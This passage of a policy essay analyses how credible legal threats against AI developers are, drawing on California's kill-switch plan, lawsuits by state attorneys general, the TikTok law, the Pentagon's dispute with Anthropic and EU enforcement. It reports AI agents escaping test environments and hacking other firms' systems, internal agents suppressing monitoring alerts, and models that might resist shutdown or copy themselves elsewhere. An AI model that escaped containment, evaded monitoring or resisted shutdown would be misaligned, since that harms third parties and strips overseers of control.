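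The order was a poor way to get developers to follow rules, though, because Anthropic had no published rule to follow. The company says that American officials had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before its release, and that the letter gave no details of the security concern. Hoefer notes that the government already tests advanced models but has no published standard for which findings lead to which restrictions. If a cautious developer is about as likely to lose its model as a careless one, the threat gives developers no reason to be careful, although it does give them a reason to stay on good terms with the Commerce Department.

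Another government might also find it hard to defend a similar order in court. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog argues that the letter required a licence for the models themselves, whereas the export rules cover the release of controlled items, and the department has said that potential access alone isn't a release. Anthropic held that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but under a statute with a fair and transparent process.

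### California's shutdown proposal

California is trying to write such a statute, two years after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a weaker version, SB 1047. That bill would have required developers to be able to turn off the models they directly controlled. Newsom objected that it covered large, expensive models regardless of their use and ignored smaller ones that might be dangerous (*Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*, Los Angeles Times, 2024). He had also warned of a "chilling effect on the industry" (*California Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes first-in-nation AI safety bill*, CBS News). SB 53, which he signed a year after the veto, left out the shutdown requirement.

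Newsom changed his mind after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped their test environments and attacked other companies' systems. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes his order of 18 September, which asked state agencies for recommendations on a "kill switch" and on wider incident reporting. The agencies published their recommendations on 18 November, the same week California's attorney general sued OpenAI over one of the attacks.

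SB 1047 would have required developers to keep a shutdown switch, and the new plan would also let the state order them to use it. Saxena reports in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* that the state could do so only if a system poses an imminent danger and its developer is unable or unwilling to contain it. A developer that contains the danger itself would therefore avoid the order, an assurance that was missing in the Fable 5 case. Newsweek's *Gavin Newsom wants California to have power to shut down "rogue" AI* (2026) describes the plan as several layers of intervention rather than a single on-off switch.

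A law would also have to settle how certain officials must be before they act. Suppose a needless shutdown would cost $1 billion and a justified one would prevent $20 billion of harm. A shutdown is then worthwhile on average if the chance that the danger is real exceeds about 5%. If officials could contain the same danger by disabling one feature, at a cost of $100 million, a chance of 0.5% would be enough. A duty to choose the least restrictive measure that works would therefore protect developers and also let the state act on weaker evidence. If officials had to think the danger more likely than not, they could not order the full shutdown at a 40% risk. The proposal is mainly about harms that nobody can put a price on, and these calculations leave them out.

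Wiblin writes in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, a commentary in favour of the plan, that the shutdown order would take effect immediately. A developer that went to court would start with its model already switched off, unless a judge suspended the order. This would prevent developers from running the model through years of appeals, but it would also make a mistaken order more damaging. Wiblin expects developers to challenge the power on due process grounds and to argue that California is regulating beyond its borders.

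Officials also need to know about a danger before it causes harm. Newsweek reports that the plan would cut the deadline for reporting most serious incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, with a 24-hour deadline for imminent catastrophic risks. An AI agent can do a lot in 24 hours, and the state would still depend on the developer to notice the danger and report it truthfully.

A shutdown order helps least when a developer is unable to contain its model. If a model has copied itself to someone else's servers, or a thief has copied it there, switching off the developer's computers leaves the copy running. Officials would have to find the copy and persuade the owner of the servers, or a foreign government, to act. They couldn't recall a model that its developer had already published for anyone to download. The plan tries to prevent some of these failures. Wiblin explains that developers would need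 a shutdown procedure checked by an independent evaluator. They would also have to test whether a model could resist the procedure or copy itself elsewhere, and whether outsiders could get access to the controls. A test can show that a procedure worked when tested, but a more capable model might find a way out that the testers hadn't thought of.

A developer might refuse to obey a shutdown order. A bill in the US Congress, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown and fine developers up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Three weeks of defiance would cost at most $420 million, less than half of the €1 billion that a three-week lead might be worth to a developer. The bill covers only systems already offered to others and excludes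 incidents during structured testing. It might therefore not have applied to one of the attacks that prompted it, which began inside an OpenAI test with an unreleased model.

At the start of December, California's plan was still not law. Newsom said on 23 November that his administration had drafted a bill, and he wanted the legislature to pass it within 30 days, before he left office. Legislators could introduce it when they returned on 7 December. Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, told CalMatters that he would work to put "real shutdown authority into law".

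Wiblin explains that an ordinary law passed in 2027 wouldn't take effect until January 2028. An urgency measure would apply as soon as the governor signed it but needs two-thirds of both houses. Democrats hold that many seats, but a small group of them could demand a weaker shutdown power in return for their votes. A law passed by simple majority in a special session would take effect about three months after the session ended.

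## When authorities within one country disagree

Congress, the president, the courts and fifty state attorneys general can all affect whether anyone punishes an American AI developer, and they often disagree. Their disagreement weakens a threat only when they need one another's consent to carry it out.

### How the decision rule changes the odds

Suppose three authorities know that a developer has broken a rule, and each is willing to punish it with probability 0.5, independently of the others. The chance of punishment depends on how many of them must agree, even though they disagree equally often in every case. If all three must agree (a joint-consent rule), the chance is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%. If any two are enough, it is 50%. If any one can act alone (a single-actor rule), the developer escapes only if all three decline, so the chance is 87.5%.

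Real authorities rarely decide independently, because they follow the same news and hear from the same lobbyists. In the table's model, they sometimes all share one view, which is equally likely to favour or oppose punishment, and otherwise decide independently.

| How often they share one view | All three must agree | Any two are enough | Any one is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 12.5% | 50% | 87.5% |
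| Half the time | 31% | 50% | 69% |
| Always | 50% | 50% | 50% |

When authorities tend to share the same views, a threat that needs all of them to consent is stronger, because they are more likely to all agree. A threat that any one of them can carry out is weaker, because if one declines to act, the others probably will too, so ten agencies that all follow the president's lead pose hardly more of a threat than one.

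If a punishment then has an even chance of surviving in court, the chance that it takes effect falls from 87.5% to about 44% when any one authority can impose it, and from 12.5% to about 6% when all three must agree. The real gap may be narrower, since a case that all three authorities accepted is probably stronger than one that only one accepted.

Pre-emption, in which national law overrides state law, can remove some enforcers. If two of the three authorities are states and Congress overrides their laws, the chance that at least one authority acts falls from 87.5% to 50%. Even a 40% chance that Congress does this before the states can act lowers the figure to 72.5%.

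Having many independent enforcers also makes it more likely that one will punish a developer by mistake. Suppose each authority would punish a compliant developer with probability 5%. Under the single-actor rule, a compliant developer's risk of punishment is 14%, which is 73 percentage points lower than a guilty developer's. Under joint consent, compliant developers are almost never punished, but the gap is only 12.5 points. If each authority's error rate were 20%, the single-actor gap would shrink to 39 points, slightly less than the 40 points when any two authorities are enough. The case for requiring authorities to agree is therefore stronger when they are worse at telling guilty developers from compliant ones.

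### When the opposition supports a threat

Disagreement also gives the target information. Kenneth Schultz modeled this for military crises around the turn of the century. A government knows how willing it is to fight, but its foreign opponent doesn't. The main opposition party at home knows much of what the government knows but wants to take its place. The opposition does better to support a threat that is likely to succeed and share the credit, but it gains by objecting if the government is bluffing or heading for a damaging failure.

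Suppose a target thinks a government's threat is equally likely to be serious or a bluff, and expects the opposition to support 80% of serious threats and 30% of bluffs. If the opposition supports the threat, the target's confidence that it is serious rises to 73%. If the opposition objects, it falls to 22%. The target would learn nothing from an opposition that supported every threat or objected to every threat. A government that expects its rivals to expose its bluffs should also bluff less, so even the threats they oppose may be more believable than those of a government that nobody dares to contradict. Unlike the theory of audience costs, this argument doesn't depend on voters punishing a leader for backing down.

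Schultz studied military disputes between states and found that targets resisted less often when the threatening state was a democracy, as the model predicts. He also examined the Fashoda crisis of 1898, when Britain demanded that a French expedition leave the upper Nile. Britain's Liberal opposition publicly supported the Conservative government, and France withdrew. A year later, the Liberals were divided over British pressure on the Transvaal. The Transvaal didn't give in, and the Boer War followed.

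The statistical evidence has been contested since Alexander Downes and Todd Sechser pointed out that many of the disputes in such datasets involved no explicit threat. When they looked only at explicit demands, democracies were no more successful than other states. Fashoda is ambiguous too. Britain had far more forces nearby, so the Liberals may have supported the threat because it would obviously work. In AI policy, an opposition party may also know little more than the developer does about whether officials are willing to punish.

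### The law that TikTok's owner could outwait

In 2024, Congress threatened to ban the video app TikTok from the United States unless its Chinese owner, ByteDance, sold it. Both parties supported the law. The House of Representatives passed the first version by 352 votes to 65, and the Senate passed the final version by 79 to 18 as part of a package that included aid to Ukraine. President Joe Biden signed it in April, giving ByteDance until 19 January 2025 to sell. Two days before the deadline, the Supreme Court upheld the law without dissent.

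After that, enforcement was up to the executive branch. Donald Trump, who had campaigned on saving TikTok, took office on 20 January and ordered the Justice Department not to enforce the law for 75 days. The law allowed one extension of up to 90 days if a sale was well under way. Trump issued four more such orders that year, and Congress didn't make him enforce the law. Bipartisan support had been a poor guide to what would happen, because the legislators who backed the law weren't the ones who would decide whether to enforce it.

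The law set penalties of up to $5,000 per user for companies that distributed or hosted the app. A company that served 50 million of TikTok's roughly 170 million American users risked up to $250 billion, and even a one-in-a-thousand chance of paying that has an expected cost of $250 million. Apple and Google removed TikTok from their app stores as the deadline arrived. TikTok also took itself offline, complaining that the outgoing administration had not given its suppliers enough assurance. It came back the next day after Trump promised an order protecting its suppliers, so the companies that hosted it evidently trusted his promise. Apple and Google did not restore the app until 13 February, when they had letters from the attorney general saying that they would not be penalised.

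ByteDance was much slower, closing its deal on 22 January 2026, a year after the original deadline. The deal gave mostly American and other non-Chinese investors control of a new company running the US app. ByteDance kept 19.9%, just under the law's 20% limit, and licensed its recommendation algorithm to the new company. Critics doubted that this satisfied the law, which also forbade cooperation over the algorithm, but the law let the president decide what counted as a sale.

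Apple and Google thus acted on the threat before anyone enforced it. They had little to gain from carrying one more app and an enormous amount to lose, and a later administration might have decided to prosecute them. ByteDance had an entire business to protect, and each postponement gave it another few months of revenue. The law probably still helped bring about the sale, since ByteDance had refused to sell for years and the postponements always had an end date. But the law was not the only cause, because the United States and China were holding trade talks at the same time and Beijing had to allow the deal.

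### State threats that Washington opposes

The president could stop enforcement against TikTok by doing nothing, but he can't stop enforcement of state AI laws that way because state officials enforce them. In an executive order of 11 December 2025, Trump sought a uniform national policy that would discourage states from regulating AI. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) describes the order as a threat to SB 53, California's law on frontier models. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, objected that the federal government was refusing to regulate AI while telling states not to regulate it either.

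An executive order directs federal agencies but can't repeal a state law. Only Congress or a court can make SB 53 unenforceable, so the Justice Department created a unit in January 2026 to challenge state AI laws in federal court. *US Justice Department sets up AI task force* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the department's new Super Intelligence Task Force is absorbing that unit. The administration now calls AI "super intelligence." The task force will therefore coordinate both federal cases against people who misuse AI and lawsuits against states that regulate it.

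The task force may also make federal prosecution a little harder. According to the National Law Review (2026), under a memo of 13 October prosecutors should notify the task force, if it asks, when they want to open an AI investigation and before they bring charges or settle. The memo doesn't appear to require the task force's approval. But notification tends to slow investigations, and it gives a company's lawyers another office to appeal to. A prosecutor who could previously act alone may in practice be unable to proceed if colleagues in Washington object.

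The White House has preferred voluntary commitments. In late September, the heads of leading AI companies went to Washington to endorse a federal vision that Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* (2026) describes as favouring self-regulation. At the time, California's governor was deciding which of dozens of new AI and privacy bills to sign. Signing the accord that came out of the Washington meeting gives a company no defence against a state's lawsuit.

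State attorneys general come close to a single-actor rule, because each can sue under their own state's laws. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped onto the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In a letter of 3 August, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 colleagues told OpenAI that it might have broken consumer-protection and data-privacy laws. They told it to preserve its records and asked it to stop tests that prompt models to carry out advanced hacking until it could show it could run them safely.

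All 15 are Republicans, like the president, so OpenAI couldn't dismiss the letter as opposition politics. If each had an independent 10% chance of suing, the chance that at least one would sue was 79%. Settling with one of them would reduce it only to 77%, which gives a developer little assurance that its legal troubles are over. But if all 15 were waiting for the same evidence or political signal, the risk may have been nearer 10%.

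California's case over the hacking was the first by any state, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. Several attorneys general said they were investigating, but none of them had sued over it by mid-November. States had been quicker to sue over harm to users. The Florida Attorney General accused OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, of putting speed and profit ahead of users' safety. Reuters reports that a bipartisan group of eight states sued in October over claims that ChatGPT had coached people to hurt themselves or others.

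That August, OpenAI put a two-week pause on some training of models intended for release and kept its largest planned run on hold, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The attorneys general had requested something different, a halt to hacking tests. Their letter may have contributed to the slowdown, but the only evidence is the timing, and the hack itself gave OpenAI plenty of reason to slow down.

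### The first accusation under SB 53

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. In February 2026, six weeks after the law took effect, the watchdog group the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking it. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it rated as a high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI's framework required special safeguards against deception and sabotage by such models, and the Midas Project said OpenAI didn't appear to have put them in place.

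OpenAI denied this, arguing that the safeguards applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods, which it believed this one could not do (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the company had no definitive test for such independence. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI should have clarified the rule before releasing the model.

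The dispute exposed a weakness in what the law requires. Developers who write the rules that bind them can make those rules loose and explain afterwards what they meant. Stricter enforcement won't solve this unless the attorney general or a court is willing to reject a developer's reading of its own rules.

The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the law but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No SB 53 case against OpenAI is known to have followed. Other developers could take the silence to mean that OpenAI had complied, that an investigation was still under way, or that the state was unwilling to bring a case. A developer inclined to take risks would presumably assume the last.

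### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

The Hugging Face attack was much more serious, but SB 53 apparently didn't cover it. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that Wiener called this a mistake. SB 53 concentrates on catastrophic risks, which AGORA records as involving death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, amendments to the bill also limited some categories of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm. As enacted, the law counts a developer's loss of control over a model as a critical incident in its own right only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face didn't injure anyone.

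Attorney General Rob Bonta therefore had to rely on two much older and broader laws when he sued OpenAI in a San Francisco court on 16 November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and its law on public nuisances, which are activities that harm or endanger a community.

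The unfair competition claim depends largely on what OpenAI told people. The complaint alleges that the company promised strict control and constant oversight of its tests while removing safeguards from experimental models, and that it missed or ignored signs that agents had already escaped. The state doesn't have to show 50 casualties to prove that such statements were misleading. The nuisance claim concerns the continuing danger to anyone with a computer connected to the internet, and a court that accepts it can order OpenAI to remove that danger before anything worse happens.

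The state wants court orders requiring safer testing and development. It also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and pay penalties. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) puts the penalties at $2,500 per violation for each defendant. According to the complaint, OpenAI has admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If the court counted 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000. They could be far larger if the court counted every misleading message that reached a customer. A California court counted Johnson & Johnson's misleading marketing materials for pelvic implants this way, and an appeals court upheld penalties of $302 million.

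An order to change how OpenAI tests its models could matter more than either sum, because it might slow the company down. But such an order could take years to obtain, and the two laws are so general that developers can't easily tell how much containment is enough. A specific rule on testing would give a careful developer better assurance.

Much of the state's evidence comes from OpenAI. Besides the 80 losses of control, Bonta cites OpenAI's reports that its internal agents could suppress monitoring alerts and that more capable models are harder to supervise, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). IBTimes UK cautions that the 80 cases are the company's own count of losses of control, not confirmed cyberattacks.

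OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has found. It pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published and promised to keep working with Bonta's office. Anthropic and Meta had also disclosed similar escapes. Developers that see OpenAI's reports quoted against it may publish less.

But the complaint also accuses OpenAI of disclosing too little. It alleges that the company answered subpoenas with public material and redacted messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. A developer that hides its incidents risks the same accusation if someone discovers them. If the state settles, how it treats voluntary reports will strongly affect whether the case encourages honesty. Other developers would have a reason to report if the settlement penalised OpenAI for withholding information and gave it credit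 for what it had published.

Suing OpenAI was potentially expensive for California. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) cites a report that the state attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and says this money helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus. However, Californians elect their attorney general separately from the governor. This division made the threat of a lawsuit easier to carry out, because Bonta could sue without the governor's consent, and the governor, who has to balance the budget, would have to deal with most of the effects of lost investment.

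OpenAI had asked California in August to extend SB 53 to models still in training. The Next Web notes that the company had once opposed the law. OpenAI hopes that compatible state laws will eventually become a national standard. A firm that expects to be regulated may prefer clear rules that also bind its rivals, and under a broader SB 53, OpenAI would at least have known more precisely what the state could punish.

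### The Defense Department's threat against Anthropic

The federal government carried out one of its threats in early 2026, and the courts then disagreed about whether it could legally do so. The Defense Department had demanded that Anthropic let it use the company's AI model, Claude, for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 27 February to agree and threatened to designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers through which an adversary could sabotage military systems. Officials also talked of using emergency production powers to compel the company's cooperation. Together, the two threats implied that Claude was both a security risk and essential.

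Anthropic refused, and Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products. The department made the designation official in early March. Anthropic sued, and on 26 March Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked both measures, finding that the government had probably retaliated against the company for publicly criticising it. But the department had also relied on a second law, under which challenges go straight to an appeals court in Washington. On 8 April that court declined to suspend the designation under that law while it considered the case. Anthropic could again work with other agencies but remained excluded from defence contracts.

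The executive branch did not need anyone else's consent to punish Anthropic, which made its threat credible, but the company still did not change its position. Anthropic's defence contract was worth up to $200 million, but losing the trust of its staff and customers by giving in might have harmed it more than losing the contract. It may also have expected to win in court.

Court review of this kind weakens a threat without removing it. Suppose an exclusion costs a developer $100 million a month and would otherwise last a year. An even chance that a court will suspend it after one month reduces the expected loss from $1.2 billion to $650 million. The developer still loses $100 million in the first month whatever the court decides, so an official can impose that loss even with a weak legal case.

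OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours of Anthropic's deadline and said the contract preserved similar limits. OpenAI may have feared the same treatment, but it may also have seen a commercial opportunity, because Anthropic had just lost a large customer. Either way, the episode is poor evidence that such threats make developers safer, since the department was demanding fewer restrictions on its use of AI.

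### What the November elections could change

The Congress elected on 3 November takes office on 3 January 2027 and could override state AI laws, but that would be difficult. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, more than either party has. In July 2025, senators voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill that needed only a simple majority. A bill that overrode state laws but also set real federal penalties might attract more support. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, told the Guardian that he wanted a national law with mandatory safety standards and a mechanism for pausing development, and that he expected the opportunity to come early in 2027.

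Such a law would replace many possible enforcers with one. If the federal agency was willing to act, developers would face a clearer demand and fewer wrongful cases. If the president didn't want to enforce the law, states might be unable to step in, and the result could resemble what happened with the TikTok law. Congress could reduce that risk by also letting state attorneys general enforce the federal standard.

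A party with a majority in either chamber also controls its committees, which can demand documents from developers and officials without passing a law. This helps detect violations and may embarrass an agency that ignores them, but it can't make a president punish anyone.

Wiener predicted in February that outside audits, which SB 53 left out, could return under California's next governor. Elections are also changing who can carry out the threat that the 15 Republican attorneys general made in August. The attorneys general of Alabama, Oklahoma, South Carolina and Texas ran for other offices instead of seeking another term, so their successors will decide in 2027 whether to sue.

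## When European governments and regulators must act together

American authorities can often punish a developer without one another's consent, while punishment in the European Union more often depends on several governments or regulators. The EU has threatened to fine governments over budget deficits since the late 1990s and companies over their handling of personal data since 2018. Its threats against AI developers are much newer.

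### Fines for budget deficits

Because euro countries share a currency, heavy borrowing by one can push up interest rates for the rest or force them to pay for a rescue. The EU therefore limits a government's annual deficit to 3% of GDP. Under the original rules, a euro country that ignored repeated warnings would have to hand over a deposit, which would become a fine if the country still did nothing. The charge could reach 0.5% of GDP a year. Under this joint-consent rule, finance ministers in the Council of the EU had to approve each step by a qualified majority, which takes account of each country's size. Many of the ministers could expect to need leniency themselves one day.

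In 2003, France and Germany were over the EU's 3% deficit limit, and the European Commission recommended moving both cases one step closer to sanctions. On 25 November, EU finance ministers failed to reach the qualified majority needed to adopt the recommendations. They instead suspended the procedure and accepted promises from the two governments, over the objections of Austria, Finland, the Netherlands and Spain. The Commission sued, and in July 2004 the Court of Justice annulled the suspension because the ministers had departed from the procedure. But it also held that the Commission couldn't challenge their failure to adopt its recommendations. Governments could therefore lawfully stop a punishment by failing to agree on it. The French and German deficits fell below 3% as their economies recovered, and the EU closed both cases in 2007.

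The euro crisis led governments to reverse the voting rule in 2011. A fine that the Commission recommends now takes effect unless a qualified majority rejects it within ten days. The country concerned has no vote, so 18 euro countries could vote on a fine in 2016. If they had all been the same size, a fine would have needed 12 supporters in an ordinary qualified-majority vote but only seven under the reversed rule, because 11 opponents could not have rejected it. If each government had also been equally likely to favour or oppose the fine, independently of the others, the reversal would have raised the chance of a fine from 12% to 88%.

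Spain and Portugal tested the new rule that year. Spain's 2015 deficit was 5.1% of GDP, against a target of 4.2%, and Portugal's was 4.4% when it should have been below 3%. On 12 July, the ministers agreed that neither country had taken effective action, which obliged the Commission to recommend a penalty. The standard fine was 0.2% of GDP, or about €2.2 billion for Spain and €360 million for Portugal, but the Commission could reduce or cancel it. Two weeks later it recommended fines of zero, and the ministers let that stand.

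The reform made it hard for governments to block a fine, but it did not make the Commission more willing to recommend one. If the Commission recommends a real fine in one case out of ten, the overall chance of a fine is about 9% even with the reversed vote. The reversed vote also made the Commission's leniency hard to overturn, because ministers who wanted to restore the fines would have needed a qualified majority.

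The Commission had good reasons to hesitate. A fine would have added to the deficits. Britain had voted to leave the EU a month earlier, and a fine would have given opponents of the EU elsewhere a grievance. Spain had only a caretaker government. Even Germany's finance minister, Wolfgang Schäuble, usually a defender of strict rules, reportedly telephoned commissioners to argue against fines. The harm from a fine would have been immediate, while the benefit, a more credible threat against the next government to overspend, was distant and uncertain.

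No country has ever paid a fine for an excessive deficit, but the EU has fined governments for misreporting their figures. Spain paid €18.9 million in 2015 because the region of Valencia had hidden health spending, and Austria paid €26.8 million in 2018 over the accounts of Salzburg. Those fines were small, and a recession can excuse a deficit but not misreporting. AI regulators may likewise find it easier to punish a developer for a misleading answer than for a dangerous model.

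Martin Larch and Stefano Santacroce, economists who worked for the EU's fiscal advisory board, found that governments met the EU's fiscal rules only a little more than half of the time between 1998 and 2019. But Francesca Caselli and Philippe Wingender of the International Monetary Fund compared actual deficits with an estimate of what they would have been without the 3% limit, and found that surpluses and very large deficits had both become rarer as governments moved towards a 3% deficit. The limit therefore had some effect without fines, perhaps because bond investors and voters used it to judge governments. Investors can also punish a government without a vote by other governments. Spain owed about as much as it produced in a year, so a rise of 0.2 percentage points in the interest rate on its whole debt would have cost as much each year as the one-off fine it faced.

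The EU couldn't fine Hungary over its deficit because Hungary doesn't use the euro, but Hungary gave way when the EU withheld money Hungary was expecting. In March 2012, ministers decided to suspend €495 million of Hungary's development funding for the following year. They lifted the suspension in June because Hungary had adopted new savings.

In 2024, the EU cut the fine to at most 0.05% of GDP every six months, payable until the government acts. For Spain in 2015, that would have been about €540 million each time. The smaller fine might be easier for a reluctant Commission to impose, but nobody has tested that yet.

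### Data-protection fines and the Irish regulator

The General Data Protection Regulation, or GDPR, lets regulators fine a company up to 4% of its worldwide turnover for misusing personal data. When a case crosses borders, the regulator in the country where the company has its main European base takes the lead. For Meta, Google, Apple and TikTok, that country is Ireland.

The lead regulator investigates and drafts a decision, and its counterparts in other countries then have four weeks to object. If they can't agree, the European Data Protection Board, which includes all the national regulators, decides by a two-thirds majority, or by a simple majority if it misses its deadline. The lead regulator must follow that decision. Other regulators can therefore toughen a weak penalty, but only after Ireland has drafted its decision.

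| Case | Fine in the Irish draft | Final fine |
|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp, unclear privacy information (2021) | €30m to €50m | €225m |
| Facebook, personalised advertising (2023) | €28m to €36m | €210m |
| Facebook, data sent to the United States (2023) | None | €1.2bn |

The Board's objections led to a much larger fine in each of these cases. One explanation is that regulators elsewhere could demand a severe penalty without risking jobs or tax revenue in their own countries. Ireland's treasury would receive the money, but Ireland also depends on these companies for jobs and a large share of its corporation tax. The Irish regulator denies being lenient. In the case about transfers to the United States, it argued that adding a fine would be disproportionate because it was already ordering Facebook to stop the transfers.

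The order to stop the transfers never took full effect. Facebook had about five months to comply, but before the deadline the European Commission approved a new data agreement with the United States that made the transfers lawful again. The data-protection regulators had agreed on a punishment, but its main part depended on trade diplomacy they didn't control.

The campaign group noyb, which brings complaints itself and wants more fines, calculated from the Board's figures that only 1.3% of cases between 2018 and 2023 ended in a fine. This figure doesn't measure the chance that a violation is punished, because many complaints are trivial or mistaken and many violations never lead to a complaint.

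Fines take even longer to collect. Ireland's regulator has imposed more than €4 billion in fines since 2020 but had collected only around €20 million, or about 0.5%, by the start of 2026. Companies appeal, and they don't have to pay until an Irish court has confirmed the fine, so even a company that expects to lose can delay payment for years.

Even so, companies changed their behaviour before any regulator had imposed a large fine. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg followed more than 27,000 websites and found that, in the week after the GDPR took effect, sites used 15% fewer outside technology suppliers for European visitors. Most of the reduction had disappeared by the end of 2018, but it lasted among advertising suppliers, which regulators were watching most closely. Firms seem to have feared a strict regulator, seen little enforcement, and relaxed except where they still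 expected it.

Mert Demirer and colleagues found a longer-lasting change, with European firms storing 26% less data than comparable American ones two years after the GDPR took effect. But a firm can store less data and still break the law, and some compliance was superficial. Midas Nouwens and colleagues examined consent pop-ups on popular British websites and found that only 11.8% met minimum requirements the researchers had drawn from European law.

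The law has an emergency exception that lets one regulator act alone. In July 2023, Norway's regulator temporarily banned Meta from using Norwegians' behaviour to choose advertisements without their consent, and from August it fined Meta one million kroner (about €90,000) a day for ignoring the ban. Meta announced on 1 August that it would start asking Europeans for consent. The EU's highest court had also ruled against Meta in July, so Norway's action doesn't fully explain the change, but Meta had held out for years against the slower procedure. Italy did not need this exception to ban ChatGPT on its own in 2023, because OpenAI then had no main base in the EU and so no lead regulator to protect it from the others.

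### Who enforces the AI Act

The AI Act puts the Commission in charge of regulating the companies that train general-purpose models. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, argues that this avoids the fragmentation that has slowed data-protection cases across 27 countries. But the national regulators who raised Ireland's fines in data-protection cases have no similar power here. If the Commission is reluctant to punish a developer, no board of national authorities can overrule it.

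National authorities still supervise most AI products. Mondaq explains that the Commission's AI Office covers general-purpose models, systems that companies build on their own models, and AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. If a bank builds a loan-scoring system on another company's model, the AI Office supervises the model and a national authority supervises the scoring system. If something goes wrong, each regulator could blame the part that the other supervises.

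The European Commission says in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* that the AI Office may use its formal powers against a model's developer when compliance dialogues are not enough. The office can then demand information and, if the answers are insufficient, evaluate the model itself or appoint outside experts to do so.

Under its *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), the European Commission can demand a model's source code, its weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and every level of access that the developer's own staff have. It can also tell the developer to switch off logging that would show what the inspectors were testing. With this much access, officials depend less on knowing which documents to ask for.

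If the Commission finds a breach or a serious risk, it can require the developer to fix the problem or, in extreme cases, to withdraw the model. Christoph notes that a developer can instead offer commitments, which the Commission can make legally binding before closing the matter. The developer can then settle without admitting guilt, and the Commission avoids a long case. But if the Commission accepts vague promises in the first settlements, other developers will learn that they can settle the same way.

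A developer has at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings that come before a fine. The Commission normally has five years from the end of the violation to decide on a fine, and investigative steps interrupt that period. When there is an urgent risk of serious harm, the Commission can keep a model off the market on a preliminary finding of a breach, before it opens fine proceedings, though no such order is known.

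### The first requests for information

The AI Office first used its formal powers in August 2026, within four weeks of getting them, to send AI companies requests for information. The first requests almost certainly went out on 24 August, the date given by both Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, and Wright (2026), in *AI Round-Up*. Mondaq's date of 29 August can't be when the first ones went out, because Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, had already reported them on 26 August.

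The recipients were in the United States, Europe and Asia. According to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said that about ten companies with the most advanced models had to answer questions about safety. She said that about 20 others had to explain how they dealt with copyright and what data they had used to train their models. Mondaq reports that the companies in the copyright group had neither published the required summaries of their training data nor taken part in the AI Office's informal dialogues.

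The developers most likely had to reply, even though the letters were titled "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers in Europe. Mondaq explains that, for certain AI systems, a company may ignore a "simple" request but can be fined for a misleading answer. These requests, however, concerned general-purpose models, and a separate article of the Act obliges developers of those models to supply what the Commission asks for. Virkkunen had also told the European Parliament that requests would become mandatory in August, as Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Christoph puts the maximum fine for ignoring a request at 1% of turnover, but Article 101 sets it at 3%, the same as for other breaches.

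Virkkunen said in November that the companies with the most advanced models had answered. That is mild evidence that the threat gets companies to complete paperwork. But a large developer can easily have its lawyers write a careful reply, so the answers are very weak evidence of whether it would delay a model.

### OpenAI, Anthropic and models still in testing

After AI agents escaped from tests at OpenAI and Anthropic over the summer and carried out attacks, the European Commission convened a special meeting of its scientific advisers on 9 October to discuss the loss of control of models. Five days later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating both companies. Relying on that report, *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) states that the companies had already handed over documents voluntarily,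 but that the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests.

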